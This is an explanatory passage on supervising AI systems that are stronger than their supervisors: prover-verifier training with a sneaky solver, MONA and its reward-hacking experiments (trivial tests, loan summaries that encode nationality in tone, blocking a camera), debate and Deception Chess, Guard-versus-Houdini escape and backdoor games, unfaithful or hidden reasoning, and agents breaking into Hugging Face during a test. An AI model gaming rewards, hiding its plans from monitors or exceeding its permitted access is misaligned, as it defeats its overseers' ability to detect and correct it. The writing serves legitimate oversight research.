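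Their alternative adds a much smaller model that learns to check solutions. The large model plays two roles: a helpful solver, rewarded most for correct solutions that convince the checker, and a sneaky solver, rewarded most for wrong solutions that convince it. In each round, the researchers train a new checker on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then train the solver against it. Including the sneaky solutions is meant to stop the checker from accepting solutions just because they look right.

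Over the rounds, the helpful solver became more accurate and people became better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often. It was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They think it may be avoidable if one model solves the problem in whatever way works best and a second rewrites the solution for people.

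The method worked when the checker used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the checker was as large as the solver, it didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, and people found the solutions hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself, but they say poorly chosen training settings may be the cause.

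In the human tests, people checked solutions to easy problems under a time limit. Most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves with more time, so the limit only imitates a real gap in ability. The training also needs an answer key, which is missing in the cases where people most need help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers would stay clear on others, but they didn't test this.

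They also warn that training a model to show working that pleases a reader might teach it to hide its intentions. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed something close to this when they penalised a model each time a monitoring program found plans to cheat on coding tasks in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but no longer wrote down its plans.

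### Mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour

An observer who doesn't know that a demonstrator is adapting to him may misinterpret what she does. If you assume the courier's left turn is her normal route, you will copy a 6-minute trip when she knows a 3-minute one. The mistake doesn't always do harm. If a robot assumes the office worker's paperclip and staple are an expert's choice, it will conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, when it may be 0.49, but it will still make 50 of each, as she wanted.

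The opposite mistake, assuming that a demonstrator is teaching when she isn't, can be worse. Suppose a different courier can reach A equally quickly by either road, but can reach B only by the right-hand road. She goes right. If you assume she is simply making a delivery, you put B at 67 percent, because half the couriers going to A would also go right. If you assume she is teaching, you are certain of B, because a teacher going to A would have gone left to make her destination clear. You would then be certain of the wrong address if she was just making a delivery to A and happened to go right.

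In 2019 Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan compared the two assumptions for any game in which the person and the robot share a reward. They proved that when the robot doesn't know whether the person is teaching, taking her behaviour literally is the more robust choice. A robot that takes a teacher's actions literally still tends to infer the right goal, whereas one that expects teaching reads too much into ordinary actions.

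### Demonstrators who want to be misunderstood

Each of these remedies assumes that the demonstrator wants the observer to reach the right conclusion. The office-supplies game ensures this by giving both players the same reward. A courier who wants you to think she is going to B only has to take her shortcut and say nothing. If one courier in five wants you to guess wrong and will take whichever road achieves that, a left turn can make you at most 80 percent sure of A. An honest courier's longer detour can raise that figure only if a dishonest courier wouldn't bother to take it.

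Explanations carry the same risk. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's own model, and they point out that without this rule the robot could give explanations it knows are false. The robot can still choose which truths to tell. An explanation can be complete by their definition and still leave the observer with other false beliefs, as long as those beliefs don't make this particular plan look wrong.

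Kirchner and colleagues also trained a "sneaky" solver that was rewarded only for convincing the checker. In each round they kept training it until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct. Later checkers generally took longer to fool, but people became no better at judging the solutions. In a pilot study the researchers describe as flawed, people found the sneaky solver's errors harder to spot in later rounds. The solver was trained only against a small model, but what it learned seemed to help it fool people too.

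## Rewarding only plans the supervisor can foresee

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded their sneaky solver for fooling a checker. A program can also learn to mislead its supervisor without anyone intending it to, if doing so raises its reward. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a program scores well on its stated reward through behaviour its designer would reject if they understood it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat move 37 as a warning and propose a way of training AI systems that removes the incentive for some reward hacking, even when the supervisor can't recognise the hacking.

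### Why an unfamiliar strategy was safe in Go

Farquhar and colleagues start with Go. AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning, and its designers wanted it to win, so a strategy that reliably wins is good even if nobody understands it. Most tasks have no such reward. If a company rewards a program for profit or favourable ratings, the reward only approximates what the company wants, and the approximation may fail in situations nobody anticipated. A strategy that earns a high reward but makes no sense to anyone may then be a discovery like move 37, or it may exploit an error in the reward. They argue that supervisors can't count on telling which it is, or even on noticing that they need to check. Waiting for the result doesn't settle it either, because if the reward is faulty, so is the measure of the result.

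In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Much research on supervising strong AI systems tries to expand the range of strategies people can evaluate, while their method tries to remove the system's incentive to use strategies outside that range.

### The immediate reward and the supervisor's forecast

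Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the last step. The first term is the reward now, and the second is the reward the agent can expect later. If an odd action at step 5 leads to a large reward at step 50, training makes that action more likely, whether or not anyone knows why it works.

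MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the second term with a forecast:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$, the approval, is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the supervisor can see why each step should help when the agent takes it. She can put as much work into the estimate as she likes, such as by asking the agent to explain itself or having a team research the likely consequences for months. But the estimate must not depend on what happened after the action.

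MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that earn the high reward together but not separately. For example, an agent might first disable a check and then do something the check would have caught. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a better rating needs only one step, and MONA does nothing to stop it.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives that each kind of training creates. Using a diagram of causes and effects, they count the agent as having an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that training credits to that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later situation and reward, while under MONA it includes only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. If the agent disables a check today, it therefore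 gets no credit for the rewards this makes possible tomorrow.

The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already contains its main assumption, that approval doesn't depend on later events. The agent still has an incentive to make its action look good to the supervisor. It may also do things it has no incentive to do, by accident or because it picked up a long-term goal elsewhere in its training.

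Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a harder objection to this kind of training in 2020. Filan (2025) put it to David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, in an interview. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the supervisor approves the first paragraph because she can tell the book will sell well. If she doesn't realise the book will be propaganda for AI, her approval rewards the first step of a bad plan. Lindner conceded that a harmful plan could earn the highest possible reward under MONA. He thinks the agent is unlikely to learn such a plan in training, because it would have to stumble on early steps that already look better to the supervisor than honest ones.

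### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

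After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned it unchanged. This agent earned a high reward but did badly on held-out tests. The MONA agent wrote better code, although it earned a lower reward. Both agents received the same rewards at each step, but under MONA the reward for the code didn't count towards the choice of tests. The pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

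Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct and so should have earned full marks. Lindner answered that the rater probably scored thorough tests higher even though nobody had told it to, as a human supervisor would. So MONA needs a supervisor who at least slightly prefers the better plan. If both kinds of test had earned the same approval, the agent would have had no incentive to choose one over the other.

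In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. They invented data in which nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

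The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

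The monitor mattered less than the design suggests. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still concealed nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Lindner also suspects that stronger training might teach even a MONA agent to use accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries, since this would take only one step.

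The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both in. The step penalty for a full game of 50 steps was only 0.5 points, so pushing in the second box raised the agent's score whenever there was time.

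To calculate approval, the researchers trained a separate policy to push in a single box and estimated how well it would do after each of the agent's moves. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy push in its one box, so it earned the agent no extra approval. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. The researchers then gradually increased the number of steps the agent optimised over, and it began blocking the camera once it could look far enough ahead to reach the second box. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit, so the method can correct an agent that has already learned a trick as well as keep one from discovering it.

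### How good the forecasts have to be

In the grid experiment, the approval came from a policy trained on the correct reward, which a designer who needed MONA wouldn't have. To imitate a less reliable supervisor, the researchers added random errors to the forecasts. The agent then had to look further ahead itself to do the task well, but the trick still took the same number of steps, so the range of safe horizons narrowed. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave good results with these errors. A designer outside the laboratory wouldn't know where this range ended.

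Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that considers only the first step takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets a total of −91.

Random errors are also easier to cope with than consistent ones. The professionals' rule about the fourth line in Go was a consistent error, and a supervisor who relied on it would have marked down every move like move 37. A supervisor who consistently overrated the first step of a reward hack would do more harm. Lindner expects such consistent overrating to be uncommon but calls it an open question.

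Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal forecasts with learned ones. One simple model predicted the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted the chance that it would lead to reward hacking, and the approval was the difference. The first two rows below come from data that DeepMind had released, not from a full repetition of its training:

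| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last agent usually did neither, and because it could barely push a box, it had little opportunity to cheat. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so Heath can't tell whether longer training would have brought back competence or reward hacking. The forecasts also came from models that had learned to recognise reward hacking from examples, whereas MONA is meant for supervisors who can't recognise it.

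A more accurate forecast can be less safe. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used that decision's score as the approval. The agent again learned to put nationality into the summary's tone, because the tone swayed the fixed copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden nationality. They would correctly forecast a high score, and the supervisor would approve the summary without learning the reason for it.

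Filan points out that a supervisor is safe if she foresees both the high reward and the trick behind it, or neither, but not if she foresees only the reward. He suggests that this could easily happen if the agent sets up a company or another program to do the work, because she might be confident that it would succeed without being able to picture how. Lindner thinks the problem is unlikely when a person imagines the steps herself, but agrees that a prediction market could create it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the supervisor should usually judge an action's usefulness herself, assuming that the agent will carry on with the task but without seeing what it does next.

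### What would have happened to move 37

Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Go gives its only reward at the end of the game, so the immediate reward for the move was zero, and MONA would have had to rely entirely on the supervisor's forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that move 37 gave AlphaGo a 55 percent chance of winning and the best conventional move gave it 52 percent. If the supervisor forecast the conventional move correctly but gave move 37 only 50 percent, ordinary reinforcement learning would still favour move 37, while MONA would favour the conventional move and lower AlphaGo's chance of winning by 3 percentage points.

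The supervisor would only have needed to rate the move above the alternatives once she saw it, not to think of it herself. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that a strong amateur would have done so but thinks a top professional might have. He notes that Lee took the move seriously on returning to the board. But Lee could have taken it seriously without preferring it, and Filan concedes that the professionals didn't see why it should be the best move. Lindner suggests that a team of experts debating the move might have come to prefer it.

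A compromise would let the agent optimise over several moves before the supervisor judges the position. Filan says that many surprising moves by Go programs make sense about ten moves later. Ten moves might not have been enough for move 37, if Hassabis is right that the stone proved decisive a hundred or so moves later, because the supervisor would have had to see its value long before then.

MONA could still produce a player stronger than its supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent will do at least as well as the supervisor if her approval of each move is the result she could expect by playing on herself after it. The agent always picks the best move by her forecasts, which she may not manage in her own games. AlphaGo Zero went much further by repeating this kind of improvement, each time learning from the results of its own stronger play. MONA rules out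 that repetition because the forecasts would then depend on what the agent had achieved.

Nobody can work out from the theorem how much strength an AI would lose this way. Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's forecasts and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea but didn't commit DeepMind to it.

### When the loss is worth accepting

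MONA excludes strategies like move 37 along with the harmful ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incomprehensible strategy is worth 10 points more than the best foreseeable one if it is brilliant, but loses 1,000 points if it exploits an error in the reward. MONA is then the better choice if more than about 1 percent of the incomprehensible strategies that training finds are exploits. In Go, none are exploits, so MONA could only make AlphaGo weaker.

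Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They didn't recommend it for the systems of that time because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking did serious harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by AI agents.

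In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically rate a chatbot's individual responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Lindner calls this "kind of MONA already", because the chatbot gets no credit for how later responses turn out. MONA makes more of a difference for agents that work on long tasks. A developer might let an agent work for an hour and then rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. Lindner would make each step as long as possible without giving the agent time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

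Single-step reward hacking can also do more harm when steps are longer. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that such tricks are easier to detect than multi-step ones and usually do less damage, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation. That is plausible for short steps, but if a single step is an hour's work by a very capable agent, a supervisor could miss a great deal.

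A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post objected that enough training would teach an agent to take actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Someone replied that a judge who sees the whole history is unlikely to repeat a mistake at the next step. If an agent booking a restaurant table wrongly clicks on the menu, the judge can then approve of its going back. The person replying also recommended showing the judge each action's immediate result. Another commenter suggested having AI systems argue about each step in front of a human judge, and marking down any step the human can't follow, even if it is correct.

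## Judging advice and explanations from a stronger system

A supervisor who can't see why a step is good can ask a more capable adviser. But the adviser may be mistaken or dishonest, so the supervisor has to decide how far to trust advice she couldn't have come up with herself.

### Deception Chess

In late 2023 some users of LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, acted out this situation in chess. A weak player played a program that would normally beat him, while three stronger players advised him by text chat. One adviser wanted him to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose.

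*Deception Chess*, a post by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game, in which he was the honest adviser. He rated the player very roughly at 800 to 900, the program at 1200 to 1300 and the advisers at 1500 to 1600. At those ratings, the player would score about 9 percent against the program without help. The player won, though the program made this easier by giving away pawns.

The player still didn't work out whom to trust. At the end he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the program collapsed before he could exploit it. At move 21 he talked the player out of an active queen move by warning that the queen might end up trapped. The liar thought the move was the best one and had made up the danger, but a chess engine later showed that the danger was real. Zane, the honest adviser,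 had supported the move, which could have led the player to lose the game.

At move 30 Zane recommended what looked like a sacrifice, because he thought it led to an easily won endgame. The others were suspicious, and the player chose another move. The second liar was easier to spot, partly because he kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. He said afterwards that he couldn't back down, since an honest adviser wouldn't change his mind just because liars disagreed with him.

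The player mostly compared the positions that the suggested moves led to and made little effort to test the advisers. He gave extra weight to moves that all three recommended. That was sensible because one of the three was honest, but their agreement doesn't help when the honest adviser is wrong.

In the second game, a beginner played a program with an official rating of 1400. He had one honest adviser and two who were lying, all rated about 1900 on the same website. He lost, and his decisive mistake was to take a rook on the advice of one of the liars. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but the beginner was short of time, took the rook at once and lost his queen on the next move. Afterwards he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture had been lying, but he hadn't realised that there were two liars. The advisers could rarely explain more than a move or two of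 analysis to him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one found it hard to make his case sound better than the others'.

One win and one loss can't establish much. The results fit the idea that liars gain an advantage as the gap in skill widens, but the beginner also misread chess notation several times, and neither player played a comparison game without liars. A follow-up, *AI debate*, posted a chess position with a written debate about it, which at least lets many people judge the same arguments.

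### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a way to compare AI models in such contests across different games. They call the supervisor the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. They used the win rates in each game to give every model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

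| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden fault that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

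The percentages describe a chain of supervision, not a single contest. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next supervisor, and so on until the chain reaches a system 400 points above the first Guard. Every step has to succeed, so with $n$ steps the chance of success is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

where $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the two sides' ratings in the game at step $j$. The percentages use whichever number of steps works best.

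Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game against a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each extra point of the Houdini's general ability reduces this advantage by one point. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. If a model of intermediate strength splits the gap into two equal steps, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three equal steps, each succeeds 82 percent of the time and all three succeed 56 percent of the time, so adding steps eventually lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

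Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games for the Guard. Encouragingly, better judges won more often in Debate, while better debaters were no harder to judge, at least on the main set of questions.

In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their hidden faults worked as intended, and the faults that worked were no harder to spot. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent estimate presumably depends on extending the fitted lines well beyond the models tested.

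Engels and colleagues assume that those lines stay straight and that the steps don't affect one another. They also had to instruct the models to deceive, and instructed deception may not resemble deception that a model learns in training. No people served as supervisors.

### Debates before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker system decides between them. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

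Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most studies, that answer is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their errors in an earlier study because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

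*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about them, and chose again.

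Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. With a single adviser there was no real change, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92. The debates clearly moved people away from their false beliefs, but the evidence that people ended up doing better than chance is weak, because guessing would give at least 53 right answers about 9 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, wasn't statistically significant.

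AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already answered most questions correctly, so debate had less room to help. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When several similar AI judges discussed a debate, a lone dissenter who had the right answer gave in more often than one who had the wrong answer. The reverse was true in mixed panels.

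### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or object before the judge decided. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

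| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63%, 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61%, 29% | 15.7 |

The two small differences are within the margin of error. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, tending to summarise the objection as testimony instead of testing it. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the second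 pair has a wider gap than the first.

Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Because they had only five pairs, the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. They suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate, but a supervisor can do that only with problems whose answers she already knows.

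Advisers can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step. In one set of tests, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow than a debate, but there is less protection if both advisers make the same mistake or collude to deceive the judge.

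Judging becomes harder when verdicts are used as training rewards, because the models learn what persuades the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that AI judges of school-level maths are easy to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds a critic to the training. One model writes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters became more accurate at maths but also learned to exploit their judge.

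### Training on mistaken approval

An evaluator can also reward the wrong behaviour without hearing any argument. Lang and colleagues describe a software assistant that can hide error messages, and we can use their example to work out when this happens.

The assistant first installs a driver, worth 1 point to the user. It can then stop, or try to install a second program that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and a visible failure costs 5. A hidden failure costs 6, because the user would prefer to know about it. The user sees only a log, and after a hidden failure the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped after the driver. If the user thinks that such a log conceals a failure with probability $q$, she values it at

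$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(1-6) = 1 - 6q$$

Ordinary training on her feedback favours whatever she values most on average:

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value, case 1 | Value to the user, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Value to the user, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and shows any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

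In case 1 the installation works half the time and $q$ is 50 percent. The assistant should try the installation openly, but hiding failures earns better feedback, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Openness would earn better feedback only if the user were more than 83 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. If hiding a failure loses $r$ points beyond those lost for the failure itself, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, so the more a user minds concealment, the less suspicion is needed to discourage it.

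But suspicion can also lead to the wrong behaviour. In case 2, the installation works only 10 percent of the time and $q$ is 90 percent. The assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so training favours an open attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that she has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

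They prove that when training on partial observations replaces a truly best policy with one that only looks best, the new policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

If the designers know what the user believes when she sees each log, they can count a low score for a silent log partly against the hidden failure she suspects, and not wholly against stopping. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated user in four small cases, including the two above. Training that modelled the user's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the cases, and ordinary training produced it in none.

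The method failed in case 1. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the user's feedback can't rule out that she prefers successful installations with error messages turned off. The researchers say one of the method's three successes was also lucky, because the feedback there left a similar gap.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the idea more realistic. People don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events, so the paper describes their beliefs by features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They gave positive feedback, so training encouraged movements that only looked like grasping.

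Suppose an evaluator gives 12 points to a smooth movement that she wrongly believes ended in a grasp, and 2 points to one that she can see missed the ball. If the designers know her beliefs, they can work out that she values smoothness at 2 and a grasp at 10, so the first movement was really worth 2. If every smooth movement had looked like a grasp to her, they couldn't have separated the two values using her feedback.

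Lang and Forré prove that the feedback fully determines the values if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across what she sees. The designers don't need her exact list of features, as long as their own list can express hers. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a list from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

The remedy also needs a way to know what happened. In a simulation, a program can check whether the hand has grasped the ball. But if the feature is "this proof is correct" and the evaluator can't tell whether it is, knowing that she values correct proofs doesn't help the designers recognise one.

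### Reading the system's reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a supervisor can read that reasoning as well as watch what the model does. But the text may not describe how the model reached its answer, so reading it may not explain an unfamiliar move.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. That explanation is a good reason to believe the answer and would teach someone to add, but it is wrong about what the network did. A chess player could learn a lot from an explanation like this, but it would mislead a supervisor trying to find out why a system acted.

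A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent.

If a model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is strong evidence that the model used one, but silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Suppose a model relies on a shortcut in 10 percent of its answers, and its reasoning mentions the shortcut in a quarter of those. When the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the chance that the model used one is still about 8 percent. If the reasoning mentioned the shortcut nine times out of ten, that chance would fall to about 1 percent.

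Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A model can use a hint about a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, because the hint takes no working out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this changes with harder tasks, and found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task required written steps. Such reasoning is closer to the record of KataGo's search, which Morse could use to see what the program had considered, than to an explanation after the fact.

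Developers can weaken this evidence through training, as Baker and colleagues did when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it was harder for an overseer to detect what the model was doing from evidence such as its reasoning. A monitor that worked well on one model may therefore miss more on its successor, so developers need to test it again on each new model.

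### Inferring why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation into why they did it, based on the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

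METR thought the main motive was probably to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Either motive would explain the break-in, but the agents' reasoning and messages can help distinguish them. Messages written to coordinate with other agents have an advantage over explanations written for a supervisor, because misleading messages would make it harder for the agents to work together. However, the 700 agents' accounts can't be treated as independent evidence, because agents can repeat reasons they read in one another's messages.

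METR's cautiously worded conclusion leaves part of the question open. An agent might want to understand a scorer to do the task as its designers intended, or to get a high score without doing so, and knowledge of the scorer would help with either goal.
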